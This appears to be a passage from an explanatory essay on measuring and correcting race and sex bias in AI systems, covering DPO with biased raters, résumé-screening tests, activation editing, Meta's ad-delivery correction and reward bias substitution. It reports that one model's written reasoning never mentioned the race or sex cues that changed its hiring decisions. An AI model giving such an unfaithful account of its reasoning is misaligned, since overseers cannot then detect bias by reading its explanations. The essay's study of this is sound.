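The researchers knew of no public data in which identified raters had judged responses with markers of race or sex, so they created some. They signed each response with a first name that signalled both, and simulated 60 raters whose average bias would lead them to choose the response with the favoured kind of name 73% of the time when two responses were equally good. Ordinary DPO raised the share of responses signed with the favoured kind of name from 50% to 96%. The adjusted method removed 81% to 95% of that increase, which would leave the share between about 52% and 59%.

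This test was easy in one respect, because the simulated raters followed the formula that the method assumes. In a data set with 227 real annotators who tended to prefer longer answers, the method removed about half of the extra length that DPO had caused.

Developers cannot tell from votes alone how much of a shared preference is bias. Three raters with biases of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 towards an attribute that adds no value would vote exactly like three raters with biases of −0.2, 0 and 0.2 towards one that makes an answer better by 1.0. The method therefore keeps the attribute as common as it was in the starting model, unless the developer sets another target. Ferrara and colleagues call this choice normative. The developer must also name the attribute in advance. When the researchers named only race or only sex, the model kept its bias on the other attribute and part of its bias on the named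 one.

### Instructions and anonymous résumés

An employer that uses another company's chatbot can't change its training, but can tell it not to discriminate. In earlier hiring tests, simple instructions like this had nearly eliminated racial and gender gaps. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether they still worked in more realistic prompts.

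The researchers took IT résumés from an existing collection and varied the names to signal whether a candidate was Black or white, and male or female. They then asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles, and the researchers averaged the results over all four.

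With simple prompts, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Every gap that the added context produced favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

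Small changes to the prompt had large and unexpected effects. In the three commercial models, the gap disappeared when the researchers asked the models to reason before deciding, then returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gap was about as large without Meta's statements about diversity, which the researchers had suspected of causing it. An employer that tested its instructions on a short prompt, then added a page about the company, would not know that the instructions had stopped working.

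The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when they signaled a different race or sex, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

Removing names from résumés did not solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks added a line to the anonymous résumés saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. Models favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white. Colleges also differ in ways other than race, such as prestige.

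### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the information about race and sex inside the model, using a method called affine concept editing. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about people from two groups, such as men and women, and record its activations at each layer.
2. Find the direction u in which the two groups' average activations differ, and the midpoint b between the groups along that direction.
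3. When the model reads a résumé, move every activation v to the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

The product v · u measures how far the activation v lies along the direction u. If men average 3 and women average −1, the midpoint is 1, and an activation at 2.6 moves back by 1.6. Every candidate's activation ends up at the midpoint along this direction and is otherwise unchanged.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all of them. It also reduced the gap between colleges, although the researchers had found the directions using scenarios that didn't involve colleges. This suggests the models had favoured some colleges at least partly because of race.

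The loss in performance varied between models. On a standard test of general knowledge, Mistral Small 24B's score fell by 0.1 percentage points and Gemma-3 12B's fell by 3.7. A cruder edit, which set the position along the direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

This is the strongest of these results for a language model, because the correction kept working when the prompt changed. However, it covers only two races and two sexes, and a developer would have to find a separate direction for age or disability. The correction also requires access to the model's parameters, so an employer that rents a commercial chatbot would need the provider to make the edit.

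### Correcting who sees an advert

A company can also leave its model unchanged and adjust the output, as Meta has done on a large scale since 2023. According to the Justice Department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the department alleged in June 2022 that Meta's algorithms discriminated when choosing who saw housing adverts. Meta settled within days, paying the maximum penalty of $115,054 and agreeing to build what became the Variance Reduction System.

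The system compares the people who see a housing advert with its eligible audience, meaning everyone who matches the advertiser's criteria and has recently seen adverts on Meta's platforms. For sex, and separately for race, Meta calculates

variance = ½ × Σ |group's share of the eligible audience − group's share of the advert's viewings|

Both shares are based on viewings, so people who see more adverts count for more. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but 38% of the viewings, the variance is 12%, and Meta would have to move 12% of the viewings from men to women to remove it. Meta does not record users' race, so it estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

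*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta reduces the variance. Each time a user reaches an advert space, adverts compete for it in an auction. The system multiplies a housing advert's bid by a number above 1 to make the advert more likely to win, or below 1 to make it less likely.

A reinforcement learning policy determines when to raise the bid. It receives a numerical summary of the user's activity and a noisy measurement of which groups have seen too little of the advert so far, but not the user's race or sex. After a fixed number of viewings, it gains a point for each viewing by someone in an underserved group and loses a point for each viewing by someone in an overserved group. The developers used data from simulated auctions to train a neural network to estimate how much each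 user had contributed to that total. The policy can succeed only if users' activity is related to their race and sex, so this correction depends on the same proxies that let bias persist when developers delete an attribute.

In a two-week trial on Meta's platforms, the system reduced the share of housing adverts with a variance above 10% by 76% for sex and 54% for race. The settlement set targets for the share of adverts that must stay within certain limits. The consulting firm Guidehouse checks the results, and Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024. For adverts with more than 1,000 viewings, the results were:

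| Limit on variance | Target share of adverts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, but Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside by buying 36 pairs of adverts. The adverts in each pair were identical, except that the researchers labelled one as a housing advert, which switched the system on.

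Meta's system clearly changed who saw the adverts. Black users accounted for 60% to 65% of the viewings of an advert for a hair product without the system, and 43% to 44% with it. But the system reduced the number of people an advert reached by an average of 9.8%, and raised the cost of reaching each thousand people by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the advert. Researchers call this levelling down, because the gap shrinks without anyone gaining. It isn't inevitable, since Imana and colleagues reached more people in every group, at a lower cost than Meta's system, by dividing an advertiser's budget between groups.

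The researchers also found gaps in the settlement's terms. The targets count viewings instead of people, so an advert that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times would have no variance. The targets also give every advert equal weight. The terms allow Meta to leave 19% of the larger adverts above the 10% limit for race, and if it chose the biggest ones, these could account for 79% of all viewings. That estimate is based on the sizes of political adverts, and the researchers don't claim that Meta does this.

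### When a correction moves the bias

A correction can also change a trait that nobody meant to change. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, used GRPO to train a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Scores on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused both changes.

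This can happen whenever two traits are correlated. Say half of a model's answers are short and 60% of those sound certain, compared with 20% of the long ones, which have more room for caveats. Overall, 40% sound certain. If a penalty makes 90% of the answers short, the figure rises to

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%

although the penalty does not mention certainty.

A similar shift could occur between social biases. Raters who penalise openly sexist answers might push a model towards answers that express the same stereotype through their adjectives. Lamparth and colleagues did not test this, but Hofmann and colleagues found a compatible pattern, in which models that described African Americans favourably were still biased against their dialect.

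Lamparth and colleagues also prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses cannot rule this out. Even if the tester knows the true quality of every response, the scores can be the same whether the correction removed the bias, replaced it with another or made the answers worse. The difference appears only in the responses that a model produces after training on the new reward. None of the 30 published works they reviewed on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to show that the bias had been removed rather than shifted. They recommend training a model or selecting responses with the corrected reward, then measuring several traits, not only the one the developer set out to change.

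Corrections can also go too far and create the opposite gap. Suppose a model signs half its letters with men's names, and the reward model scores those letters 0.20 higher. Training at β = 5 would raise the men's share to 73%. A penalty of 0.20 on those letters would keep the share at 50%, but a penalty of 0.40 would cut it to 27%. The developers might not notice if they tested only for a preference for men. Amsterdam's attempt to correct its welfare model ended with a gap in the opposite direction. The hiring gaps in favour of women and Black candidates may also be overcorrections, though nobody has traced their cause.

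Developers can find such errors by retesting, which supports Mullainathan's argument, but only if they test for gaps in both directions and under the conditions in which people will use the system.

### Does training work better on people?

Mullainathan writes that implicit bias training, which tries to make people aware of prejudices they don't know they have, "appears to have a modest impact at best". He links to a 2019 field experiment with about 3,000 employees of a global company, in which Chang and colleagues gave some of them a short online diversity course. Among employees who had been less supportive of women, the course changed attitudes but not behaviour.

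One experiment with a short course is weak evidence about training in general, but it does show how much harder it is to check a correction in people than in a model. Chang and colleagues needed a control group and months of workplace records to measure the course's effect, whereas Karvonen and Marks could run the same résumés through a model before and after editing it. A successful course would also have to be repeated for each new manager.

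But an employer can change its managers' decisions without changing their minds, by hiding applicants' names or telling managers to score every applicant on the same criteria. Most corrections to AI systems are also changes to a procedure, so a fair comparison would be between those corrections and the employer's.

Mullainathan compares correcting a biased algorithm to repairing a camera that does not register dark skin, and correcting a biased person to changing a photographer who fails to see dark-skinned people. The health-care tool resembles the camera, since replacing one part corrected most of the fault. A language model that treats candidates equally until someone adds a company's name to the prompt is harder to repair, although it is still easier to test than a person.

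### Who has a reason to make the repair?

The health-care manufacturer cooperated without a lawsuit, but other companies acted only under pressure. When Meta settled, Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica that removing algorithmic bias had always been "a question of will" rather than feasibility.

Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, finds few cases in which anyone adequately corrected a discriminatory algorithm, and argues that none of these corrections would have happened without public scrutiny and legal action or the threat of it. The examples include Meta's system and Amazon's decision to drop its recruiting tool. The Amazon case fits the argument less well because Amazon disbanded the team more than a year before the public heard about the tool.

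Narayanan also thinks that companies selling hiring software have used bias audits for public relations while avoiding independent tests of whether their products predict job performance at all. A vendor could therefore correct a gap between groups in a tool that rates everyone inaccurately.

The company that can correct a bias is often not the one that loses money because of the bias or its correction. An employer may be liable if it uses a commercial model that discriminates in hiring, but only the provider can edit the model. Meta's system raised costs for advertisers, who could not see how it had changed their bids.

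Meta also extended the system to adverts for jobs and credit, where the settlement did not require it. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product advert as a job or credit advert, Black users made up 55% to 60% of the viewings, much closer to the uncorrected result than to the housing result. The variance stayed above the 10% limit that applies to most housing adverts. Even for housing, the court's oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department.
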